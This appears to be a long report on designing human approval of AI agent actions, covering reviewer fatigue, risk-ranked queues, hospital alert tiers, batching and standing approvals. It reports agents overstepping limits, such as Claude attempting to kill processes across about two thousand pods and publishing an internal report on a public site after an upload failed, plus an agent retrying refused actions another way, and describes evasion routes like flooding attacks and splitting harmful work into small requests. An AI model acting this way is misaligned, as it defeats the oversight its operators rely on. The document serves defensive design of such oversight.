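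This is much stronger evidence than the 1997 curve that Zhang and colleagues used, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts did become less willing to call women back during a session, but that the women this affected had only minimal signs of cancer. They also describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which readers found about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases in a session. So whether a rising threshold does harm may depend on what the borderline cases contain.

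Nurses who answer Sweden's medical advice line also show little sign of fatigue. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) first explored 203,100 judgements by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons, then registered their hypotheses before running the main test. They compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started an afternoon shift, when both groups were taking calls assigned more or less at random. They also compared judgements before and after breaks.

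Tired nurses did not fall back more often on their usual urgency rating or rate callers as more urgent to be safe, as they should have if they were saving effort. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no difference as under the predicted one. But the study measured shifts in ratings, not errors, and a nurse questioning a caller is more involved in the case than a developer glancing at a prompt.

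Other studies do find a decline. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. Neither result is conclusive, because busy days differ from quiet ones in other ways and nurses may misjudge their own vigilance. Andersson and colleagues also argue that in most research on decision fatigue, researchers have too much freedom to decide which pattern counts as fatigue after seeing the data.

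The closest field evidence on AI agents comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards all changes.

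Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. The change took place over months, so if it does reflect declining scrutiny, a night's rest would not reverse it. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, assume that their simulated experts start each session fresh.

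The evidence doesn't support a single fatigue curve for all kinds of review. Trained experts who set their own pace and know what they are looking for can get through 200 cases without missing more as they go. Approving a coding agent's actions is nearly the opposite kind of work, because the prompts interrupt a project the person would rather get back to and there is no fixed target to look for. The decline among Anthropic's testers is at least consistent with a low capacity for this work, but nobody has established what that capacity is. Hospitals have used pop-up alerts for much longer, and *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* still describes the optimal number of alerts as unknown.

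### Users who turn the prompts off

Turan's reviewer gets tired but keeps answering. Real users can also turn off the prompts, which reduces their catch rate to zero. Of the 290 user reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that the software had approved automatically. Some users had turned on a mode that allows every action, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

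Many Claude Code users turn off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of them may work in disposable environments where an agent can do little damage, so these figures don't show how many people turned prompts off out of exasperation.

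Even so, this is a reason, separate from fatigue, to ask less often. In the 200-request example, the reviewer who catches 78% of bad requests however many there are prevents about $62 of expected loss a day by reading the 160 routine requests. If that reviewer turned the prompts off, the expected loss would rise by about $32,000 a day. The routine requests would therefore do more harm than good if they raised the chance that the prompts are off on any given day by more than about 1 in 500.

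## How should a queue be ranked by consequence?

To put the most dangerous requests in front of a fresh reviewer, an organisation needs a risk score for each request and rules for requests that go unread.

### Building a risk score

The score multiplies two estimates:

risk score = chance that the request is wrong × harm if someone wrongly approves it

In the 200-request example, a severe request scores $10,000, a moderate one $40 and a routine one 50 cents. These scores use assumed harm figures. In practice, somebody has to estimate the harm from the value at stake, the action's reach, how reversible its effects are, and whether anything leaves the organisation.

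The value at stake is what one customer record, payment or file is worth. Reach is the number of records, machines or people the action affects, and a wide reach can make an ordinary command severe. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units that run programs in a computing cluster. Reversibility is how much of the damage someone could undo. Exposure to outsiders is a separate factor because nobody can reliably take back what they have seen. In another session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude's fallback was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

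One simple way to combine the four is:

harm = (value per item × items reached × share lost for good) + cost of exposure

The table applies this to five invented requests.

| Request | Chance it is wrong | Value × reach | Share lost for good | Cost of exposure | Harm | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 50,000 customer records, no backup | 2% | $10 × 50,000 | 100% | $0 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
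| Push code to a public repository | 3% | $1,000 × 1 | 0% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| Delete 50,000 customer records, with a backup | 2% | $10 × 50,000 | 4% | $0 | $20,000 | $400 |
| Rewrite a draft report | 20% | $200 × 1 | 10% | $0 | $20 | $4 |
| Push the same code to a private repository | 3% | $1,000 × 1 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two deletions could use the same command, so a gate that scores only the command's text would rank them equally. The gate also needs facts about the command's surroundings. Anthropic's classifier checks whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted destination. It also receives the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

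Many organisations will find a rating scale easier to use than dollars. Anthropic graded sessions flagged by its safety systems from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A scale like this can sort actions by severity, but multiplying the scores by probabilities gives strange results. A 5% chance of the deletion would score 0.35 and a 2% chance of the leak only 0.20, so the deletion would rank higher, even though the leak is far more than 10/7 times as bad. If each level stood for three times the harm of the level below, the leak would score about eleven times as high as the deletion with the same probabilities.

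Hospitals face a similar problem when they decide which drug interactions deserve an alert that interrupts the doctor. For *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (2013), Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues reviewed 20 years of literature and put the criteria they found to a panel of experts. The panel considered the likelihood of harm just as important as its severity, but harder to judge without knowing the patient. One panelist argued that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. The same argument applies when an agent proposes to delete records it could archive instead.

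### Why not rank by the model's confidence?

An agent's model can often output a confidence estimate for an action, but this can't replace a risk score because it covers only the first half of the formula, the chance that the action is wrong. Sorting the five requests above by that chance alone would put the draft report at the top and the two deletions at the bottom.

In the 200-request example, moderate and severe requests are equally likely to be wrong, so ranking by chance of error would mix them together. The ranking would be worse if routine requests were wrong 3% of the time instead of 1%, because it would put all 160 of them first. A reviewer who tires as in Turan's model, with a capacity of 25, would then be exhausted by the time they reached the severe requests. About $33,300 of expected loss would remain, compared with about $25,900 if the reviewer read the requests in random order.

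The model's confidence may also be a bad estimate of the chance of error. A model that has misinterpreted its instructions can assign high confidence to the wrong action, because the same error affects both. It helps to know whether the user asked for the action. Anthropic graded this on a second 0–10 scale, to separate harm the user had directly requested from harm the agent caused with less explicit direction.

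Past decisions are another source, but they include the reviewers' mistakes. If 2% of severe requests are bad and reviewers stop 17% of those, the logged error rate will be about 0.3%. An organisation that relied on the log would set its scores for severe requests about six times too low. Counting later reversals, complaints and incidents can correct some of this error.

### Rules for the queue

The software sorts requests from the highest risk score to the lowest, and the organisation decides how far down the list a person should read. Reading a request prevents an expected loss equal to its risk score times the reviewer's catch rate. If a review costs $1 of the reviewer's time, a request scored at $40 is worth reading even if the reviewer catches only 5% of bad requests, because the review prevents an expected loss of $2. A request scored at 50 cents is never worth reading, because even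 a perfect reviewer would prevent an expected loss of only 50 cents.

Turan uses the same trade-off with penalties instead of dollars. The penalty is 50 points for releasing an action that the gate should have blocked and at most 1 point for sending any action to the reviewer. If an action is either safe or one that should be blocked, the gate should therefore escalate it whenever the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 1 in 50. Turan's gate could not separate hard cases that finely, so escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Turan chose the 50-point penalty, and a smaller one would have raised the 1 in 50 threshold.

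Reviewer capacity also limits how far down the queue a reviewer should read, mainly because requests keep arriving. Suppose one of the four severe requests arrives at the end of the day and is bad. According to Turan's formula, a reviewer who has already read the other 199 requests has a 20% chance of stopping it, so the expected loss is $8,000. A reviewer who has read only the other 39 severe and moderate requests has a 70% chance, so the expected loss is $3,000. A reviewer who stopped after 24 requests would still be fresh. Sorting can only help with requests that are waiting at the same time, so it makes sense to keep some capacity in reserve for later arrivals.

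The organisation can release requests below the cut automatically or hold them for another day. Holding them works only if the reviewer eventually catches up. If 40 requests a day need a decision and the reviewer reads 25, the backlog grows by 15 a day and reaches 150 after ten working days. The organisation then has to release more requests automatically, find another reviewer, or slow the agents down. If it releases them, a person should still read a random sample, because otherwise nobody will learn how often the gate gives a dangerous request a low score.

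Under strict sorting, a request near the cut can also wait forever while newer, higher-scoring requests keep going ahead of it. The usual remedy is to raise a request's priority as it waits. For example, the software could double each score every working day. A $40 request would overtake a new $10,000 request after eight days, and a 50-cent request would need fifteen. This prevents any request from waiting indefinitely, but it doesn't reduce the total work, so a growing queue will keep growing. The software should also keep the original score visible, or the reviewer may mistake an old request for a dangerous one.

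A queue also needs a rule for requests that no reviewer answers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a second reviewer or a safe default, and monitoring the queue's length so that managers notice when reviews pile up. It divides actions into those the agent takes alone, those it takes while notifying an operator, and those that need approval. If a request can safely go ahead after a time-out, it belongs in one of the first two groups and did not need a reviewer. For a severe request, approval on time-out would restore the full $10,000 of expected loss.

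Blocking is usually the safe default, but blocking an agent's request to restart a failed server leaves the server down. Requests where delay does serious harm need a second reviewer on call, because neither automatic approval nor automatic blocking is safe.

### The 200 requests in ranked order

Suppose all 200 requests are waiting at the start of the day, the gate scores them correctly, and the reviewer tires according to Turan's formula with a capacity of 25. The four severe requests come first, followed by the 36 moderate ones. The reviewer is still fresh for the severe requests and the first 21 moderate ones. Reliability then falls from 98% to 70% over the other 15 moderate requests, which leaves $96 of loss from moderate requests. The routine requests come last, and most of their errors get through, but those errors cost little.

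| Order and cut | Severe loss left | Moderate loss left | Routine loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, all 200 read | $24,900 | $900 | $50 | $25,800 |
| Random order, routine released | $2,400 | $86 | $80 | $2,570 |
| Ranked, top 25 read, rest released | $0 | $600 | $80 | $680 |
| Ranked, routine released | $0 | $96 | $80 | $176 |
| Ranked, all 200 read | $0 | $96 | $61 | $157 |

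Ranking reduces the loss from about $25,800 to $157 without releasing any requests. Reading the routine requests last doesn't harm the review of severe ones, but reading all 160 prevents only $19 of loss a day, or about 12 cents a request.

These results depend heavily on accurate scores. If the gate scores one severe request as routine and releases it, the expected loss rises by about $10,000, far more than the expected loss from everything else left in the queue. Reading the routine requests at the end of the day would give only weak protection. The tired reviewer would have roughly a 24% chance of stopping the mis-scored request if it was bad, which would reduce its expected loss to about $7,600.

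Ranking also saves much less if the reviewer, like Anthropic's testers, catches 17% of bad requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. In random order, the reviewer catches an average of 8% over 200 requests, and about $36,800 of severe loss remains. If the severe requests come first, the reviewer catches 17% of them and $33,200 remains. Ranking still saves $3,600 a day, which would easily pay for the software, but more than four fifths of the severe loss remains. Each percentage point added to the catch rate for the first 50 requests would save another $400 a day.

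Ranking adds nothing for this reviewer once the gate has released the routine requests, because the remaining 40 all fall within the first 50. Even at the top of the ranked queue, only 2% of requests are wrong, so the low-prevalence effect may still make the reviewer reluctant to reject any.

### Prompts that arrive one at a time

Inline prompts can't be ranked because the user answers each one before the next exists. The software can score each request, but it can use the score only to decide whether to ask the user, release the request or block it, or how prominently to display it.

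A filter can still help a lot, as the fall from $25,800 to $2,570 in the table above shows. It also helps in Turan's simulation of a flooding attack, where an attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless ones and the reviewer answers escalated actions in the order they arrive. When the gate escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attacker a 40% chance of getting the malicious one approved. When it escalates 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance rises above zero, and about 250 to reach the maximum of 80%.

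The result assumes that the stricter filter still escalates the malicious action. With a ranked queue, the number of harmless actions would matter much less, provided the malicious action scored higher and was in the queue at the same time.

Developers can sometimes turn inline prompts into a queue by letting the agent set a risky step aside and continue with other work. For example, the agent could finish its edits and tests, then present its pending deletions together. This doesn't work when the next step depends on the user's answer. A user who waits until evening to review the queue may also find that the agent has built a day's work on a step they would have rejected.

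### Severity levels in hospitals

The largest body of evidence on treating requests differently by severity comes from prescribing software. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. In 2024, the hospital's software checked about 2.6 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions against a set of rules and flagged 123,914 of them, each at one of three levels.

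| Level | What the doctor had to do to issue the prescription unchanged | Flagged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Write a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | The rules did not allow it | 3,427 | 96.91% |

At the mandatory level, the 96.91% mostly measures the software's block, which would have stopped even a doctor who never read the alert. These figures therefore don't show that doctors pay more attention to more serious alerts. Tang and colleagues do not explain why 106 prescriptions at that level went out despite the block.

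The difference between reminders and warnings is more informative, because doctors could issue the prescription unchanged at both levels. But the two levels covered different mistakes. Alerts about wrong doses were mostly warnings, while the hospital had downgraded to reminders its alerts about drugs that did not suit the recorded condition. Doctors may have agreed more often with the dose alerts. They also had to type something to override a warning, so correcting the dose may sometimes have been easier.

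Under the written-reason rule, the software stopped 3.06% of the prescriptions for which doctors had written a reason and 40.87% of those without one. This does not mean that writing a reason made doctors careless, because doctors wrote one to get an unchanged prescription through, and the group without reasons includes all the prescriptions that doctors chose to change. If all the written reasons were for warnings, as the rules imply, doctors wrote one for about 38% of warnings, and about 85% of the other warnings ended with the prescription stopped. Tang and colleagues do not report the content of the reasons, so nobody can tell how many were good.

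When a pharmacist was online, a warning with a written reason went to the pharmacist for review. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. Of 1,384 such reviews, 295 (about one in five) timed out. Pharmacists disapproved about 20% of the prescriptions they did decide on, so at that rate they would have disapproved roughly 60 of the 295. Some of those 60 would still have been issued, because a doctor could overrule the pharmacist by writing another reason. Even so, approving prescriptions automatically after 30 seconds lets them through unreviewed when the pharmacist is busy, for example on the telephone.

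*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and the other did not. Over a year, they produced 71,350 alerts. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that varied the display and 34% at the other. For moderately severe alerts, the rates were 29% and 10%.

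The 100% acceptance rate again comes from a block, because the hospital with severity levels used a hard stop for the most severe alerts, which kept the doctor from continuing with the order. A slide presenting these results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels the comparison as "hard stop" against "not a hard stop". Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) reports that the most severe alerts were only 0.2% of the total. If that share refers to the hospital with the hard stop, the 100% is based on about 64 alerts.

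The result for moderately severe alerts is better evidence that severity levels improve attention, because these alerts had no hard stop. The slide suggests that doctors accepted more of them because they had fewer interruptions and were less fatigued. That is plausible, but the study compared two hospitals at the same time, and their doctors and software differed in other ways too. Patient Safety Solutions notes that the hospital with severity levels also required doctors to take some action on these alerts, so the extra effort may explain part of the difference.

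Labeling an alert as severe works poorly when the software doesn't also make it harder to override. Patient Safety Solutions describes an outpatient study in which doctors were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than less severe ones. The Belgian doctors studied by Van De Sijpe and colleagues overrode most alerts for very severe drug interactions, though usually with good reason.

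An experiment in Philadelphia tested stronger blocking on a single pair of drugs, so it did not compare different kinds of mistake. The alert appeared when a doctor ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Penn Medicine reports that doctors who faced a nearly complete block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial early because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none came to harm. The block prevented more risky combinations, but it also caused needless rejections, which a catch rate does not count.

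Mandatory blocking therefore explains nearly all of the 96.91% and 100% figures. It is uncertain how much doctors' attention contributed to the figures for the lower levels. These hospitals also didn't rank the alerts, since doctors saw them as they wrote their orders. Their experience supports making serious requests harder to approve, but it cannot show how much a reviewer gains from reading those requests first.

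### When people disagree about the risk

A ranked queue needs scores that people can accept, and reviewers disagree about what is risky. Turan's three simulated reviewers had an overall agreement of 0.52, but agreement varied widely between pairs. The cautious reviewer and the compliance-focused reviewer agreed fairly well, at 0.71, while the pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either of them, at 0.42 and 0.47. Turan attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in risk tolerance.

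That kind of disagreement need not change a ranking, because two people can disagree about whether an action needs approval and still agree that it is more dangerous than another. In the 200-request example, a severe request scores 250 times as much as a moderate one. Even if the organisation scored every severe request ten times too low and every moderate request ten times too high, the severe requests would still come first, at $1,000 against $400. But Turan measured agreement on labels and did not test whether the reviewers would put the actions in the same order.

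Disagreement among real experts can be much larger. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared databases that hospitals use to rate drug interactions. On the same 130 prescriptions, one database rated 343 interactions as major (44.8% of those it found) and another rated 64 (5.5%). A queue that used the first database would have more than five times as many requests at the top as one that used the second. Phansalkar and colleagues also report that databases overlap little on which interactions matter most, and that experts within a single hospital disagree.

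An organisation can reduce the problem by having several people score the same past requests separately, discuss any large differences, and write down the scale they agree on. When they can't agree, the higher score is usually safer. In the ranked example, the gate could wrongly score 21 moderate requests as severe, and the reviewer would still reach all four truly severe ones while fresh. Scoring just one severe request as moderate costs $10,000. But scoring every request as severe would put the queue back in random order.

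### Harm in small pieces

Scoring requests one at a time creates a loophole, because an agent can do a lot of damage through many small requests. Suppose it deletes the 50,000 records from the earlier table ten at a time. Each request puts $100 of records at risk and has a 2% chance of being wrong, so it scores $2. If the gate escalates only requests that score $5 or more, it will release all 5,000 requests, whose combined score is $10,000. An agent might do this with no intent to evade review, since working in small batches is normal practice with large databases, but a person or a compromised agent could also do it deliberately.

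The obvious fix is for the gate to add each request's score to those of recent requests by the same agent on the same database, and escalate when the sum passes the limit. Here, it would stop the third deletion, which brings the total to $6. The reviewer should then see the whole job, including how many records the agent has already deleted and how many it plans to delete. If each prompt covered only the next ten records, a legitimate job would produce more than a thousand prompts, none of them about the deletion as a whole.

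Running totals can miss harm when several agents share the work, or when one agent spreads it over a longer period than the gate counts. They can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions rather than their sum. For example, reading a password file and sending a message to an outside address may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the password. Turan's gate scores each action separately and leaves such sequences to other tools that examine an agent's whole series of actions.

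Approving a plan before the work starts can also help, because the reviewer sees the steps together. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, which suggests that they engage more with plans. Many of those rejections may be over matters of taste, though, and the agent can still depart from a plan after the user approves it.

### The bottom of the queue

The more an organisation trusts its ranking, the less anyone looks at low-scoring requests. Doctors in Shanghai let 99% of reminders through, and the software passed more than two million prescriptions without flagging them. Tang and colleagues had no independent standard for checking those prescriptions, so they could not calculate how many bad ones the software missed.

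Pharmacists did discover one group of errors that the checking software had missed. Children aged 3 to 11 should receive one spray of a common nasal medicine in each nostril, but the hospital's ordering system filled in the adult dose of two by default. The checking software treated this "2" as the total for both nostrils, which would have been correct for a child, so it passed prescriptions for twice the recommended dose. In the first three months of 2024, it flagged only two to four dosage errors a month for this spray. After pharmacists changed the rule in April, it flagged 3,022 in May.

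Doctors had presumably been making the same mistake thousands of times a month before anyone noticed. Reading the flagged prescriptions more closely would not have revealed it, because almost none of the prescriptions with the mistake were flagged. A random sample of 200 prescriptions from the whole hospital would have contained about three with the mistake at the May rate. The pharmacist reading the sample would also have needed to know what each system meant by "2" to recognise the error.

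## When can similar requests be approved together?

Ranking leaves the 160 routine requests at the bottom of the queue, where reading each one costs more than it saves. An organisation may still want a person to decide them, because a contract requires it or because nobody trusts the gate yet. Deciding them in groups takes much less of the reviewer's time. But people use the word "batching" for four arrangements with very different risks:

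| Arrangement | What the person decides | Decisions for 160 routine requests | What the person has seen when an action runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set review times | Each request, in one or two sittings | 160 | The request |
| Batch | A list of similar requests | 4, with 40 requests on each list | The list, and perhaps a few requests in full |
| Plan approval | A description of the work before it starts | 1 for each plan | The plan, but not the action |
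| Standing approval | A rule for future requests | 1, and none after that | Only the rule |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most commercial products still request approval for one command at a time. A research system called IsolateGPT bundles related actions into one decision. The coding agent Devin asks its user to approve a plan, and GitHub's Copilot CLI lets its user grant one permission for a whole session.

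### Reviewing at set times

Reviewing requests at set times reduces interruptions. *The Decision Packet* (2026), a software developer's account of working with several agents, describes an agent that checked the developer's websites for broken links. It fixed most of them but asked about 14, one at a time, and waited for each answer before continuing. The developer had to recover the context every time, and now has agents collect their questions on a single page with a row for each decision.

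The rows have to make sense to someone who hasn't followed the agent's work. On another project, the first version of the page used internal codes, and the developer decided none of its 15 rows. After a rewrite in plain language, the developer decided all 15 in one pass.

Breast screening provides most of the evidence on whether long sittings make reviewers careless. English screening centres group 30 to 50 women's mammograms into a batch, which a reader typically reads without a break, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a large trial. The cases in a batch share only a sitting, because two readers each still make a separate decision for every woman.

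Both readers normally viewed the cases in the same order, so if their attention lapsed late in a batch, it would lapse on the same women. The trial reversed the order for the second reader. Earlier data had suggested that a case's position mattered. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined more than 170,000 cases from one centre and found that readers called back 2.3% more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. In the trial, however, reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection, recalls or disagreements between readers. The median batch had only 35 cases, which may be too few for fatigue to matter.

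Norwegian radiologists often read much longer batches. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists, in the Norwegian data that found about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases. Their adjusted estimates show a gradual change:

| Position in the batch | Share of cancers the radiologist flagged | Readings that were false positives | Median reading time |
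|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.4% | 35 seconds |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.9% | 27 seconds |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.3% | 23 seconds |

Per 1,000 readings, radiologists raised about 11 fewer false alarms and found about 0.3 fewer cancers at position 150 than at position 10. The first column of percentages leaves out any cancer that both radiologists missed. The radiologists could also change the order of the cases, and some centres seem to have told them which cases looked suspicious. In the first three positions, they found nearly twice as many cancers per reading as after position 66. Backmann and colleagues excluded those three positions from the adjusted estimates, but similar reordering could have affected later positions.

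Breaks also affect how cautious reviewers are. In the larger English study from 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers called back about 5% of women at the start of a working day. The rate then fell, and breaks only partly restored it. If approvers behave the same way, the start of the day is the best time for serious requests.

This evidence gives some support to letting reviewers save up requests and decide them in one sitting. Neither country tried making a single decision for 40 mammograms, so the evidence doesn't support that.

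### How software builds a batch

Suppose 43 of the day's routine requests are refunds that a customer service agent wants to issue. To group them, the software first describes each request by its action (a refund), target (a customer's card), parameters (the amount and the reason) and origin (the agent and the message that prompted it). The origin matters because an agent prompted by a stranger's email may be following the stranger's instructions instead of the company's.

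The software then checks the fields that must match exactly. It could require the same action, the same agent, an amount under $50, and a refund to the card that paid for the order. This excludes a $480 refund and another to a different card, leaving 41.

Exact matching doesn't work for the reasons, because people describe the same problem in different words. The software can compare these with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how similar two lists are is

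similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The lists below are invented, with only three numbers each.

| Reason for the refund | Embedding | Similarity to the first reason |
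|---|---|---|
| Parcel arrived broken | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 1.00 |
| Item damaged in the post | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.98 |
| Manager promised a refund by phone | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.32 |

If the software requires a similarity of at least 0.8, it keeps the first two requests together and removes the third. The manager may have promised the refund, but someone needs to check. The other 40 requests form the batch.

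A batch needs a limit on size and total harm because one decision settles everything in it. Suppose all 40 refunds are wrong and the reviewer has a catch rate of 50%. The reviewer would stop about 20 if they decided each refund separately, but a single decision stops all 40 or none. The average is the same, but a missed batch lets through about twice as many wrong refunds as separate decisions typically would. The limit should therefore apply to the harm if every request is wrong, which is $2,000 for 40 routine requests. A $2,000 limit would allow only one moderate request, so moderate requests would never be batched.

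The limit should also count earlier batches, or an agent could get 4,000 refunds approved in 100 batches. But a limit on total harm can't detect steps that are harmful only in combination, the problem described in the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). Grouping by similarity may hide such a combination, because it could put the steps in different batches, each among ordinary requests of the same kind.

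The reviewer should see what the requests have in common and what varies between them. Two refunds for the same order would each look normal alone, but a column of order numbers would show the duplicate. The reviewer also needs to be able to remove one request and approve the rest. Otherwise, one doubtful refund in a batch of 40 would force them to either reject the 39 good ones or approve them all.

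Taking a request out of a batch may not stop the agent from trying again. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software professionals decide on permissions, refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach. The practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent respected the boundary. If a reviewer refuses a refund, the gate should recognise the same payment when the agent proposes it as store credit.

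An "approve all" button can approve requests the reviewer can't see. On the page in *The Decision Packet*, a filter can hide everything except the routine rows, but the button for accepting all remaining recommendations still applies to the hidden rows. In a worked example, the button would approve an upgrade to a payments service during a change freeze, so the developer settles exceptions before using it. The page also records which answers came from the button and stores them with a hash of the page's content. If the agent later changes a proposal, the hash changes too, and the old approval no longer matches.

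### Similar words, different consequences

These two commands are invented, but many real ones look like them:

- `delete-database --name orders-test`
- `delete-database --name orders-live`

The two requests share 30 of their 34 characters, and their embeddings would probably be very similar. If the first database holds made-up test orders, someone can rebuild it in minutes. The second could hold every order the company has to deliver.

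Commands can also look different but do the same thing, such as `rm -r old_logs` and `find old_logs -delete`, which delete the same folder. If the software puts them in separate groups, the reviewer makes one extra decision, whereas grouping the two database deletions could erase the company's orders. The software should therefore check that requests have exactly the same kind of target before it compares their wording.

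A rule for grouping requests should compare the properties of each target that affect the potential harm, such as whether a database is live and has a backup. It can't require the targets to be identical, since a batch of 40 refunds may go to 40 different cards. The properties should come from a maintained inventory rather than from names, because people sometimes keep real data in a database with "test" in its name.

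Even identical commands can do different things. Forty copies of "python3 setup.py" in 40 folders could run 40 different programs, so the software would have to compare the scripts as well.

### Checking five requests out of 40

A reviewer with 40 similar refunds will probably open a few and approve the rest. Suppose the software picks five at random, and the reviewer recognises any bad one among them. If one of the 40 is bad, the chance that it is among the five is 5/40, or 12.5%. If eight are bad, the chance that all five are harmless is

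32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36 = 31%

so the reviewer finds at least one bad refund 69% of the time.

| Bad requests among the 40 | Finds at least one after checking 5 | After checking 10 | After checking 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | 99.8% |

If only one of the 40 requests were bad, the reviewer would have to check 36 to have a 90% chance of finding it. A clean sample is also limited evidence that the rest are safe, because even if 17 of the 40 were bad, five random checks would find none of them about 5% of the time. If only one were bad, a reviewer who recognises bad requests only 17% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, would find it in five random checks about 2% of the time.

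Whether sampling is worthwhile depends on how errors arise. On average, 1% of routine requests are wrong and each error costs $50, so the expected loss from a batch of 40 is $20. If the errors are independent, checking five requests at $1 each costs $5 and prevents 12.5% of the expected loss, or $2.50.

Now suppose the errors have a common cause. In 99 batches out of 100, every refund is correct, but in the other the agent has misread the refund policy and all 40 refunds are wrong. The error rate is still 1% and the expected loss is still $20 a batch, but one $1 check per batch would prevent the entire loss. The wrong nasal spray doses in Shanghai also had a common cause, a single default setting.

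A sample can therefore reveal a widespread mistake with little reviewing, but it will usually miss a single dangerous request, including one that an attacker has hidden among harmless ones. The software can improve the odds of catching such a request by choosing some of the five for their high risk scores or unusual details and the rest at random. If one of the random ones is bad, the reviewer should review the whole batch rather than just remove that request and approve the others, because one bad request in five suggests that several of the other 35 may be bad too.

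### Approving a plan instead of its steps

Approving a plan replaces many decisions about steps with one decision about the whole job. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely.

Users may scrutinize plans more closely, but part of the gap would exist anyway because a plan covers many steps. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each of 16 steps, independently, they have a 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, chance of objecting to at least one. The 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because users may also reject plans over matters of taste, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

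Although an agent's direction is easy to change at the planning stage, a reviewer who approves a plan is approving only a description of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent can run into an error halfway through and choose a different method, as Claude did when its upload to an internal drive failed.

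The gate can compare each step with the approved plan and escalate any step that goes beyond it. For this to work, the plan should specify the database, the cut-off date and the expected number of records, not just "remove old records". The gate can then stop the job if the agent tries to delete ten times as many records as expected.

A second review after the work can also help. Devin asks for approval of its finished code as well as its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly recommends that the agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. This is useful for code, which the agent can edit in a separate copy and discard if the reviewer objects, but much less useful if the agent has already sent 40 emails, because it can't take them back.

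### Standing approvals

With a standing approval, the reviewer agrees to requests that don't exist yet. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

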